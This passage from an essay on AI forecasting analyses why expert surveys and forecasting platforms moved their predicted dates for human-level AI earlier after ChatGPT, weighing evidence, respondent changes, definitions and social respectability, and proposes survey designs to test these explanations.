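The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed along with the estimates. Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might arrive in 10 or 20 years, while those with "long timelines" saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30. By that standard, Erdil's median of 2040 would have counted as short.

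### Why the dates moved

New evidence explains at least part of the shift. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, though AI could perhaps already do it by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on the panel's late-2025 round, reports that test results had again outpaced most near-term expectations. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his own and others' forecasts of AI progress over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

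On average, the 2023 respondents moved their dates for 32 specific tasks one year earlier, but moved their date for high-level machine intelligence thirteen years earlier. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the same proportional cut moves a nearer date by fewer years. Suppose that someone in 2022 expected a task to be achieved in six years, and in 2023 expected it in four. The wait is a third shorter, but the date moves only from 2028 to 2027. The same proportional cut to a 37-year wait moves the date about eleven years earlier. Respondents may therefore have made a similar proportional change to both, although many of the tasks were more than six years away and 11 of the 32 moved later.

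The reversals of 2025 also fit this explanation, because people who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later. But near-term results do not show how far the dates should move. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Both groups could learn the same amount from such results and still disagree by decades.

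New respondents are a less convincing explanation for the AI Impacts shift. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. In the journal version, they also report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. These checks do not rule out an effect from people who entered the field between surveys, perhaps because they found recent progress exciting.

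New participants could have had a larger effect on Metaculus, where the harder question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and nearly 2,000 responses by February 2026. The group 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus users are unusually interested in AI. Enthusiasm for early dates may also be limited to certain circles. A reader who replied to Toner said that when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI would soon be able to do their jobs, they laughed, and one said it would not happen in their lifetimes.

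Definitions strongly affect the dates, but they cannot directly explain the AI Impacts shift, because the survey team kept the same definitions of HLMI and FAOL. They matter more for Samotsvety and for individuals who gave dates for different events. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. With the panel's stricter definition, the overall median was in the 2050s.

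People may also change how they read a definition without noticing. Someone who had used a capable chatbot might take "every task" to mean every task on a computer. Others may start to require more when they notice what a system still gets wrong. Ord, for instance, acknowledges that whether current AI counts as AGI is already debatable, but sets his own threshold higher.

The remaining explanation is that predicting early dates became respectable. Yudkowsky argued that ChatGPT's release changed which opinions lowered people's status. This is hard to dismiss because the mood changed at the same time as the evidence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers saw GPT-4, two widely signed letters about AI safety, and governments beginning to debate regulation.

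The growing respectability of early AGI dates probably affected public statements more than survey answers, which AI Impacts does not publish under respondents' names. Six of the eight researchers in Ord's 2017 exercise had already put AGI at 2035 or earlier, so someone who first heard their views after ChatGPT could have wrongly assumed they had changed their minds. Respectability alone does not explain why Kokotajlo and Jurkovic moved their dates to later years in 2025, when early dates were more acceptable than before. It could still have helped forecasts converge, since Kokotajlo moved later while Erdil moved earlier. But two people learning from the same evidence would also converge, so this pattern is consistent with both explanations.

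Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is more credible because it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computation, which they regard as independent. But these sources are only partly independent, since forecasters on Metaculus and in the 2022 tournament read Cotra's work, and everyone saw the same products. Agreement among the methods makes it less likely that a fault in one survey produced the shift, but it does little to rule out that everyone overreacted to the same news.

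The most useful missing evidence is a large group's answers to identical questions before and after November 2022. AI Impacts could survey its 2022 respondents again. If their forecast dates moved as far as the full sample's, newcomers did not cause the shift. If their dates hardly moved, the shift came mostly from a change in who took part.

To test whether respondents now read the definition of HLMI more loosely, a survey could give half of them the old wording and the other half a detailed list of what a machine must do. If they do read it more loosely, the list should produce later dates than the old wording, and the difference should be larger than in an earlier survey that ran the same experiment. Without that earlier comparison, the test would show only how people read the definition now. Testing whether respectability affected the forecasts would require dated private forecasts by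 people who also published dates at the time, or an experiment in which some respondents know that their names will appear beside their answers.

At the end of their 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated how far each of several milestones would move their forecast dates. Comparing those estimates with their actual revisions after AI reached a milestone would show whether they had changed their minds as much as they expected. A much larger revision would suggest that something else had influenced them, or that they had misjudged in 2023 how persuasive the milestone would be.
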